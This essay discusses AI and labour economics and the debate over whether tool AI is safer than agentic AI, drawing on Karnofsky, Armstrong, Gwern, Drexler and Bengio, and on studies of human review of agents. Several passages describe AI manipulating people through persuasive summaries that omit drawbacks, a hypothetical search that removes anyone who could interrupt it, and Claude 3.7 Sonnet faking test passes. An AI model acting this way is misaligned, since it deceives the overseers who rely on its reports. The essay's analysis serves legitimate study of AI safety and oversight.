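In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that making machines that imitate people could trap most people without power and with no way to get it back. People have bargaining power when they are indispensable. A company cannot own or sell the knowledge in an experienced lawyer's head, but if an AI model absorbs that knowledge, the company or the lab can own it. Workers then depend on whoever controls the technology. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but the recipients would have little leverage if the owners later stopped paying.

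Brynjolfsson thinks three groups are drawn toward automation. Technologists like to copy human abilities because they already know such tasks are possible and useful, while coming up with a new challenge that is both can be as hard as solving it. Businesspeople find it simpler to replace one task at a time than to reorganise a company. Policymakers in the United States tax labour more heavily than capital. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, the one with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that the one with no employees avoids. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

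He also argues that automation is less valuable than it looks. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had clay pots and bloodletting without labor, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, dispute the idea that using human performance as a target for AI must be bad for jobs and equality. Ride-hailing supports both sides, because automating navigation gave many people new work but made existing drivers' expertise less valuable. With apps such as Uber, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets, so almost anyone with a car and a phone could do the work. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by more than half between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to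 55% of the average for all workers.

Brynjolfsson's argument is about safety as well as pay, because he describes how people could gradually lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone. But this mechanism works at the scale of a country, so we can't infer from it whether a particular lawyer can stop a particular agent.

### What governments could do

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policy directions, some of them meant to change what developers build. Government insurance programmes pay for 43% of American health care, and public money pays for 92% of school spending, so governments could fund and buy tools that help nurses and teachers do more. Research grants and prize competitions could support similar tools elsewhere, and the government would need its own AI experts to choose well.

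Other proposals would change the incentives to automate through equal taxes on hiring people and buying software, stronger enforcement of competition law, and more say for workers in how employers use AI. Acemoglu and colleagues also want legal protection for people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and looser licensing rules so that, for example, nurses with good tools could do some of a doctor's work. 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese version of Acemoglu's July essay, adds a tax on digital advertising and a market for data created by experts.

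Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the harm it does to other companies. In the example of the ten companies, each one that automated would pay $1.8 million. Automating would then cost a company $2 million in tax and lost profit to save $1 million, so none would automate.

### Whether anyone can identify pro-worker AI

The economist Joshua Gans objects that the category of pro-worker AI is unclear. By definition, a pro-worker technology must both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes it less scarce. Education has the same effect, yet hardly anyone would conclude that schools are bad for workers. When few people could read, those who could were paid well for it, and universal schooling ended that advantage.

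One of the paper's examples, patent examination, shows the difficulty. Examiners check whether an invention is new, and they could once spend a whole day searching through thousands of documents. In 2021 the US patent office began introducing AI search, including a tool called More Like This that finds documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker.

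Suppose an examiner used to spend 20 hours on an application, eight of them searching, and the tool cuts the search to two hours. If the number of applications stays the same, the office needs 30% fewer examiners. If the office instead uses the six saved hours for deeper comparisons that were impractical before, it keeps all its examiners, and their judgment may become more valuable. If the tool lets less experienced people do the job, newcomers gain and veterans may lose. The same software could therefore be labour-augmenting, task-creating or expertise-levelling, depending on how the office uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool might only save labour and that most real technologies combine several categories.

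Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that the effect on labour depends on the economy, not on the technology. Fertiliser makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, yet they increased demand for bank branches and so for tellers. The iPhone wasn't designed to replace tellers, but it reduced their numbers by letting people bank without a branch.

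These objections make a convincing case against labelling a product as pro-worker before anyone has used it. They also count against policies that depend on those labels, such as a prize for the best pro-worker tool. Gans also finds no obvious connection between the nine proposals and a specific market failure, but that seems too strong for tax. If the tax system favours software over staff, a government can correct the bias without classifying any software.

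An AI lab that promises to augment workers is partly predicting other people's decisions. The lab can design a tool that helps lawyers with contracts, but its customers decide whether to dismiss half of those lawyers, and demand for legal work determines whether the rest earn more.

### Whether the direction of AI is a choice

Labs may have limited control over what happens to wages, but they still decide what to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) think that economic incentives and the culture of computer science have pushed researchers toward automation. They reject the view that AI inherently leads to automation, and they think other directions are technically possible and commercially promising. They propose research on agents that people can follow and work with in real time.

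Unger and Narayanan's best argument is a thought experiment about programming. Programmers have published huge amounts of source code, along with records of how they wrote and revised it. Coding agents learned from this material and therefore produce code that people can read and change. Without open-source software, labs might have trained agents to produce finished programs directly, in a form that only a computer could use. Unger and Narayanan think such agents would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. The data that happened to exist thus influenced how well people and AI can work together.

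However, choosing different data would not be enough to determine whether AI automates or augments work. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting detailed records of how people do other jobs, often in order to automate them. A lab could use a record of how a lawyer revised a contract to train an AI either to explain such revisions or to make them alone. The argument shows that the field has options, but it is less clear how freely a single lab can choose among them if customers will pay more for automation.

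Readable code affects both whether companies still need programmers and whether programmers can tell what an agent has done. The task model covers only the need for programmers.

### Why valuable labour is different from human control

The task model does not include human control over machines. The number I indicates which tasks machines do, but not whether a person understands the machines or can stop them. Suppose a company gives its contract work to an agent and hires people to approve its output. Approval is a new task, so it can raise N from 1 to 1.1 and labour's share from 0.6 to 0.7. These figures are the same whether the approvers study every clause or accept three hundred changes in a morning without reading them. Likewise, a tax system that favours hiring would encourage the company to employ approvers but would not ensure that they review the work carefully.

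The table separates the two questions. "Control" here means a person's control over the AI system or vehicle while it is doing the work.

| | Human control high | Human control low |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour more valuable** | Engineers using Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant | Couriers with hearing impairments using a voice chatbot |
| **Labour less valuable** | Ride-hailing drivers | Driverless taxis |

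Schneider Electric's tool drafts maintenance recommendations from sensor data and past reports. Engineers can correct the drafts before anyone acts on them and reportedly finish their reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to increase demand for engineers and electricians, although they have no data on wages.

The voice chatbot comes from a Chinese delivery platform, where couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building. In 2024 developers added a feature that speaks a courier's typed messages and turns the customer's replies into text. Couriers with hearing impairments had received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and couriers with hearing impairments then outperformed the others. The chatbot made their labour more valuable, but they had to trust it almost completely, because someone who can't hear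 the call can't easily tell when the software has mistranscribed an address. A mistake here might send a meal to the wrong door, but a similar arrangement could be dangerous in a hospital.

Ride-hailing drivers are in the opposite position. Navigation software made their knowledge less valuable, but they can still brake or ignore a direction to turn into a closed road. A driverless taxi eliminates the driver's job and leaves nobody in the car to steer. Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues expect driverless taxis to be safer than human drivers in the longer run. Low control is a reason to worry about errors nobody can correct, but a system that makes few errors may still cause less harm than a person.

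A product can also move between cells without any change in its technology. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that advises cleaners at a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest and checks their finished work by camera. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers through an app that hires, monitors and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products use much the same underlying technology, and they cannot predict whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. If an employer did, the cleaners would still do the cleaning and the usual economic measures might hardly change, but the cleaners would no longer be able to overrule the assistant when it was wrong.

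## Is a tool safer than an agent, and can it stay a tool?

The task model doesn't distinguish between a cleaner who can overrule an AI assistant and one who can't, but AI safety researchers have debated the value of that control since at least 2012. They disagree about whether a tool AI, which leaves every action to a person, is safer than an agent, and about whether people would keep using tools once agents were available.

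### Karnofsky's case for separating plans from actions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superhuman AI. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent pursuing goals.

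Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for the software to trick the driver, since it gains nothing if the driver follows its advice.

He expressed the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action, A, would most increase some quantity, P, given a fixed set of data, D. The agent then carries out A. The tool instead explains A to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. In a supplier negotiation, P might be the company's profit, D the draft contract and records of past deals, and A an offer to pay within ten days in return for a 3% discount. An agent would send the offer, while a tool would show it to the lawyer with two alternatives.

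If programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace the second with a good display. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software. He expected a tool to make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He also thought a powerful tool could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, because they could inspect the tool's reasoning and test a goal before giving it to an agent.

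Karnofsky had already heard three objections. One was that the most powerful AI would come from a system rewriting its own code, which would have to be an agent. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Another was that a planner may have to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the tool could ask for more data, and that people could stop reviewing particular requests once the process had proved itself. Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab now say something similar about agents. Even Karnofsky's tool could therefore gain autonomy gradually as people dropped reviews.

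The remaining objection was that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky didn't try to refute this. He said that, if true, it called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This concedes a lot, because if competition favours agents, a safer alternative helps only if companies have some reason to keep using it.

### What the summary leaves out

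In *Tools versus agents* (2012), the mathematician Stuart Armstrong replied by imagining that people asked a superintelligent AI how to prevent human suffering. Using it as a tool would be safe if it returned two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease, because people would choose the second. But Armstrong thought a real plan would be much harder to judge. It might involve running an algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a politician, or it might just be a sequence of typed commands. People couldn't work out where the steps led, so they would depend on the AI's own summary.

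The programmers would then need a standard for good summaries, and a bad standard could be as dangerous as a bad goal. If they ask for summaries that people will later agree were good, a plan's summary could meet that standard because the plan changes people until they agree. The programmers can't compare summaries of important plans and reward the best ones, because they don't know what the plans would do. They can only train the system on simple problems and make spot checks.

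Even an AI that is not superintelligent can raise the same difficulty when it edits a contract. It might propose forty edits and say they bring the contract into line with the company's playbook. That description could be true and still omit that two of the edits together move the cost of a product recall from the supplier to the company. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, so they are least likely to find the omission when the tool has a good record.

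Armstrong conceded that a tool rules out some plans. If the plan was to kill a list of people one by one, an agent could start on its own. If a tool proposed the same plan, the people carrying it out would notice what they were doing after the first deaths and stop. But this also means the plans most likely to succeed are those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an unrestrained agent.

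That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because Armstrong assumed a superintelligent planner and a plan that would transform the world. A competent lawyer with enough time can understand most contract edits, and the company can still refuse to sign. But leaving the action to a person helps less as plans become harder to understand, so a tool loses some of its safety advantage as it becomes more capable.

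### Whether good advice has to be persuasive

Much of Armstrong's argument depends on how the system scores its plans. It can score a plan by how good the result would be if people carried it out, or by how good the result will be if the system shows them the plan. Suppose one plan would save a company $1 million but has a 20% chance of acceptance, while another would save $400,000 and has a 90% chance. The $1 million plan scores higher under the first method. The second method multiplies each plan's savings by its chance of acceptance, so the $400,000 plan scores higher, at $360,000 compared with $200,000.

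The second method also rewards manipulation. If leaving out a drawback raised the $1 million plan's chance of acceptance to 95%, its score would rise to $950,000. Under the first method, the omission would not raise the score, because the calculation already assumes that people accept the plan.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) uses this distinction to argue that developers can optimise the quality of advice without optimising how likely clients are to accept it. A system could list several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the client to weigh them. This seems a good answer to the claim that a capable planner must become manipulative. But labs won't necessarily build planners this way. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing but harmful.

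The usual way of training chatbots gives some reason for that worry. Labs have people rate answers and train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. Gwern notes that raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or outside their knowledge. A model trained on such ratings learns, in part, what people accept, even if it never acts outside the conversation.

### Plans that include the planner

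Other arguments concern what happens inside a tool before it displays anything. Gwern quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes software whose programmer specifies only what counts as success and leaves it to find a solution. A sophisticated search must decide where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. Bostrom feared that it might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the search. He thought it might then be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could at least see what goals governed its behaviour.

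To carry out such a plan, the software needs some way to affect the world while it is still searching, such as an internet connection and a company credit card that let it rent a server. Restricting that access is therefore a separate protection from asking a person to approve the final answer. Even a product that only returns answers may still need such restrictions, because it can use the internet while preparing them, as the background model in Thinking Machines Lab's live system does when it searches the web during a conversation.

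Armstrong's later essay, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), argues that a good plan uses all the resources its owner has, including the AI. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A less obvious version of that plan would have people consult the AI constantly and follow its advice.

Readers objected that compilers, digital watches and repair manuals have never turned into agents, and that a tool told to do one finite task and then stop should do so. Armstrong replied that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan could still be a way to create an agent.

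Each side is right about a different kind of tool. Google Maps can only suggest routes, and following one doesn't turn it into an agent. A language model can suggest almost anything people can write down. If a manager asks one how to clear a backlog of 5,000 contracts, "set up an AI agent" is a sensible answer, with no hidden motive behind it. The manager can decline, which is the protection Karnofsky had in mind, but may well accept because the advice is good.

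### When the person is the slowest step

Gwern's essay gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it becomes faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose an AI spends 30 minutes preparing each contract and a lawyer spends 30 minutes reviewing it, so h is 0.5. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even if the AI's work were instantaneous, the process would be only twice as fast, because the lawyer would still need 30 minutes.

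Removing the lawyer becomes more tempting as the AI improves. At first, it cuts the time from 60 minutes to 30, making the process twice as fast. Once the AI needs only three minutes, removing the lawyer cuts the time from 33 minutes to three, making the process eleven times as fast. A company might then remove the lawyer even if the AI made somewhat worse decisions.

Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to its rivals. But when a program goes wrong, people may not find the fault until the losses are large.

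A person using a tool can eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

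Gwern also argues that people who ask for advice usually want the task done for them. A traveller who wants to arrive without driving asks for directions because the car can't drive itself. This is a strong reason to expect demand for agents, though it applies better to chores than to choices people enjoy making or feel responsible for.

### Where the economic argument is weaker

The limit of 2 applies to one sequence of work with one reviewer. A company with hundreds of contracts waiting can hire another lawyer and review twice as many at once, so the obstacle becomes cost instead of time. Half an hour of review also matters little if the supplier takes a week to reply. Trading is an extreme case because every trade is urgent and the market responds immediately.

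Review can also be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $50 per contract and catches every serious error. If one contract in 1,000 contains an error that would cost $100,000, review saves an average of $100 per contract, twice what it costs. If the AI improves until only one contract in 4,000 contains such an error, review saves an average of $25 and the company loses money on it. This calculation covers only the company's losses, so if a bad contract leads to faulty brakes and other people pay for the accidents, the company may stop reviewing long before society would want it to.

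Drexler separates tactical from strategic decisions. He expects the need for speed to favour AI control of tactical actions such as launching a defensive missile. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time. Governments have spent decades planning nuclear strategy, for example, even though the plans provide for very fast responses. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority without falling behind their rivals.

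This is plausible for a decision that someone recognises as strategic. But an agent could sign 1,000 routine contracts that together leave a company dependent on a single supplier, without anyone deciding that it should be. Drexler also suggests a leader under time pressure could scan a list of good options and choose by instinct. That leader would have authority but not meaningful control, which requires enough time and understanding to judge the options.

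Much software has stayed passive. A spreadsheet or word processor does nothing until someone uses it, and autonomous spreadsheets have not replaced ordinary ones. Many users want a predictable tool and would gain nothing from one that started work by itself. But Microsoft has now put its legal agent inside Word, a program first sold in 1983. Agents can change how people work without replacing tools, because they can operate the same tools that people do.

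Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them will persist. Adoption could still differ widely between industries.

### Choosing actions in order to learn

The second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. An AI that can choose its actions can also choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Gwern finds such choices at every stage of machine learning, from a model selecting the relevant parts of its input to a program searching for better model designs.

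A model that can choose its own questions can need far fewer examples. Suppose it has to learn the contract value above which a company always consults its finance director, and the threshold lies between $0 and $1 million. To find it to within about $1,000 from randomly chosen past contracts, the model would need something like 1,000 examples. If it can choose a value and ask whether the director would see that contract, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten questions, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. The number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to the logarithm of 1/ε.

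Acting also exposes a system to situations missing from its training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Models trained only on human games could struggle against some strategies so bad that no person would play them, because the training data contained no replies to them.

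These examples support a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws. When a model gives one clause more weight than another, the choice is part of a calculation and has no effect on the supplier. AlphaGo learned by acting inside a simulated game, but its operators could still have used the finished system to suggest moves to a human player. Labs therefore have a strong reason to let models act during training, but not yet a reason to let the finished product act without approval.

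How a product is trained still matters to the people who use it. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. Its engineers later switched to reinforcement learning, which took account of how recommendations affected later viewing. In a talk that Gwern cites, the lead researcher called the switch YouTube's biggest launch improvement in two years and said the system could lead users toward "a different state". The recommender still only displayed a list, and a person made every click, but the engineers had trained it to influence what people did next.

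Gwern suspects that even Google Maps fits Karnofsky's description badly. Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase usage, and drivers who follow the routes alter the traffic that the software measures. The map doesn't drive the car, but the company and its software together adjust their behaviour to get a result. The boundary between tool and agent therefore depends on how much of the surrounding business one includes in the system.

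### The proof that agents can do everything tools can

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. An agent can behave exactly like a tool by restricting itself to communicating. If other actions sometimes help, the best agent performs better.

This is correct for the best possible systems, but Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and must operate long enough for the gains from experimenting to outweigh the losses. Real agents can fail to meet these conditions. Suppose an AI can accept suppliers' terms without asking, and accepting gains the company $1,000 in 95% of cases but loses $100,000 in the other 5%, for an average loss of $4,050. After ten cases, there is a 60% chance that the AI has not seen a single loss and would learn to keep accepting. A tool that could only recommend accepting would at least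 give a lawyer the chance to refuse.

The proof also covers only performance on whatever task the developers measure, which may leave out much that people care about. If an agent can take every action a tool can, it can also cause harm in every way a tool can, and in some ways a tool can't. The reasoning used to show that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool therefore also implies that the worst agent is at least as dangerous as the worst tool.

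### Intelligence without one central agent

Drexler proposed that AI services, each with a limited task, could together do anything a general agent could do. General intelligence would therefore not require a single system. One service would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. In his model case, a superb translator might need to know history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. By training it for quality and efficiency, developers would also train it not to spend effort on anything else.

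A company could divide its contract work this way, with one service to extract the terms, a second to compare them with the playbook, a third to draft changes and a fourth to check the draft for mistakes. Each would be easier to test than an agent responsible for the whole job. But if the company set each service to start the next automatically, and added one that sends emails, it would have an autonomous contract system made of limited parts.

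Drexler recognised this danger, writing that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He also expected advanced services to make it easier for people to build dangerous agents on purpose. His proposal is best read as a safer way to organise AI development, with agents as one product among many.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak separated intelligence from agency in another way, by comparing a language model to a forklift in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). With a forklift, Barak is stronger than Olga Liashchuk, a champion in strength competitions. A language model could likewise add intelligence to whoever uses it, whether a person or an AI agent.

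As evidence, Barak estimated in the comments that 99.9% of the computation used to build a model such as GPT-3.5 went into predicting text, and the rest into making it a useful chatbot. Training on existing text allows trillions of small corrections, whereas a system that has to act and wait for a reward learns far more slowly. Barak accepted that people would build useful agents, but he thought most of their intelligence would come from a predictor that many other agents could share. He therefore considered a world of competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though he said it might be no safer.

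The estimate describes the models of 2023. Labs have since put much more effort into training models on long tasks, as Thinking Machines Lab did for Inkling 2 Small, so the predictor's share of computation has probably fallen. That share also doesn't measure the share of risk, just as most of a forklift's weight is in its frame and engine, but a small change to the steering decides whether it hits someone. One of Barak's readers objected that developers can easily turn a predictor into an agent, citing AutoGPT, a program that does this.

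### A tool that checks agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has tried to design a powerful AI that stays a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would not train it to please or imitate people. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea.

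Such a system could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the theory that a proposed change to a brake supplier's contract is harmless, and 10% to the theory that the change removes a safety inspection, which would lead to harm 30% of the time. The overall chance of harm is then 3%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the change, while a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

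This design addresses two of the earlier difficulties. A system designed to estimate probabilities accurately has less incentive to produce persuasive summaries than one designed to win approval. And if software does the checking, the agent doesn't have to wait for a person, so a company could use the guardrail without giving up the agent's speed. But the design would not restore human control by itself, because the agent and guardrail together still act without a person approving each step. Someone also has to define harm and choose the limit. Bengio's proposal also depends on the guardrail modelling the world accurately enough to identify what a very capable agent is doing. Gwern's argument about learning is a reason to doubt that a system that never acts could keep up with such an agent, although it could still recommend experiments for people to run.

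In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which functions to run and whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. The researchers argue that the risk to people rises as users give up control, and they oppose building top-level systems, though they accept that agents below that level can be useful.

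One of the paper's examples is a 1980 false alarm, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence for human checks when the people checking have other sources of information and the authority to wait. A lawyer who sees only the AI's summary of a contract has nothing to compare it with. The paper makes a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't measure how often systems at each level cause harm, so we can't use it to estimate how much safety a company gains by moving down one level.

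### What the years since have shown

Karnofsky wrote that tools should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work, but he began to doubt this within a few years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason AI experts weren't worried about the Singularity Institute's arguments. He changed his view as he got to know the field better.

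In a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that AI researchers had seemed largely uninterested in the institute's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. He also gave technical reasons for changing his mind about tools. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. Google Maps can display the scores of the routes it rejected, but a neural network has no such list for its developers to read. He still saw some potential in tools, but he thought the approach was more likely to be infeasible than he had before.

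Language models then made Karnofsky's original prediction look more plausible again. Labs trained them to predict text, and the early ones did little besides answer questions, yet they were far more general than the specialised tools of 2012. In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited him with partly foreseeing this, but argued that Gwern was winning because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

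Evidence from the next two years supported Gwern more clearly. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a coding agent between February and June 2025. All three agents could read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Labs increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models for this kind of work, and products have since gained autonomy by several measures.

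Gwern's essay puts too much emphasis on systems that learn by acting, since most of the knowledge in today's agents came first from predicting text, as Barak said. Drexler was right that AI could speed up AI research without one system rewriting itself in secret. But he expected many specialised components, and labs now rely heavily on general models instead. Those models do some of the research as agents, as Inkling 2 Small did when it fine-tuned a smaller model.

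Armstrong's example is outdated in one respect, because a current chatbot asked how to prevent human suffering suggests medicine and aid, not killing everyone. Readers of the 2023 assessment made a similar point about a machine told to fill a cauldron. In older arguments, the machine floods the room to be completely sure of success, but language models usually interpret such a request as the person intended. This makes absurdly literal plans less of a worry, but it does less to remove the danger of a plausible summary that omits something important, since a model that interprets people well can also predict what they will find convincing.

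Training models to act has brought back a version of the older problem. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs become more driven and agent-like as labs train them to be more effective. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. One would expect that behaviour if training rewarded passed tests. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim, because a model can learn to cheat on a test without becoming more driven in general. A programmer who used the model only for suggestions would still have had to spot the fake solution.

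Turning a tool into an agent now takes very little work. The same model that advises a lawyer can negotiate by itself once a developer connects it to an email system. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can forbid this in its terms of use and watch for violations. If the lab has published the weights, it can still forbid this in the licence, but it can't see how people use the copies they run themselves.

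## Do people who work with AI assistants stay in control?

Karnofsky argued for tool AI on the assumption that people could ignore suggestions they disliked, as a driver can ignore Google Maps. Researchers have since tested how doctors and programmers respond when an AI assistant is wrong, and Anthropic has studied how directing agents all day affects its own staff. Their findings bear on each condition for meaningful control, starting with time.

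### Six hours of agent work for every human hour

Anthropic's employees are among the first people to run out of time to check their agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was 19 to one in the company's research teams, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that the six-to-one figure excludes agents that nobody directs.

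The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains the calculation, which assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. In hours, it comes to:

tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60) = tokens / 20,000

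A marketing employee, whose agents write 240,000 tokens a week, would therefore need 12 hours to read them. The table gives the results by department, with the implied word counts.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Implied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
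| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6,360,000 |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading nonstop could read less than half of it. The estimates may be low, because they are based on 250 words a minute, a pace for ordinary prose. At 100 words a minute, a more realistic pace for checking a liability clause, the legal department's reading time would rise from 26 hours to 65.

People don't need to read everything an agent writes to stay in control, just as managers don't read every email their staff send. Much of an agent's output is likely to be search notes, abandoned drafts and code for a chart that someone will look at once. The person checking it must still be able to find the errors that matter after reading only a small part.

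Random sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose an agent edits 1,000 supplier contracts a week, and a lawyer has time to read 50 of them. If the agent mishandles one contract in ten, the lawyer has about a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one mishandled contract. If only five of the 1,000 contain a serious error, the chance of seeing one falls to about 23%, and raising it to 95% would mean reading around 450 contracts. The lawyer would do better to check the safety-critical parts of every contract and sample the rest, as long as the agent doesn't decide which parts are safety-critical.

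Summaries have to meet a harder standard, which is to mention whatever would have changed the reader's decision. Armstrong doubted that programmers could enforce this for a superintelligent planner, but a company could test it for ordinary contracts. Each month, a second lawyer could decide on 40 contracts by reading the full text without the summaries, then compare those decisions with those of the lawyer who saw only the summaries. Two lawyers who read the same full contract will sometimes disagree, so the company would also need to know how often that happens.

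*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, a model that did its part instantly would make these sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while eliminating the waits would make them five times as fast. That potential speedup is a strong incentive to stop making agents wait. The waiting time is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviews the work, since agents also wait when their users are away.

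Some employees have responded with more automation, setting up agents to sort other agents' requests and review their output. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Sorting matters because the agents judge urgency poorly. One engineer compared them to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box and with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to a long-standing finding in safety research that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

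So far the quality of the code doesn't seem to have suffered. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports on a study that compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the company deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as people's code. However, engineers did not adopt agents at random, and a company whose engineers have less time to read code may find fewer reasons to remove it.

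### Why people miss errors they could have caught

People can miss problems even when they have time to look. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed operators supervising automatic controls in industrial plants and other systems. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to handle whatever they could not automate. Operators must watch for hours for faults that rarely occur, which people do badly. When a fault does occur, they have to take over a process that is behaving strangely, using skills they have had little chance to practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

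Researchers in aviation later described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on this in medicine. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

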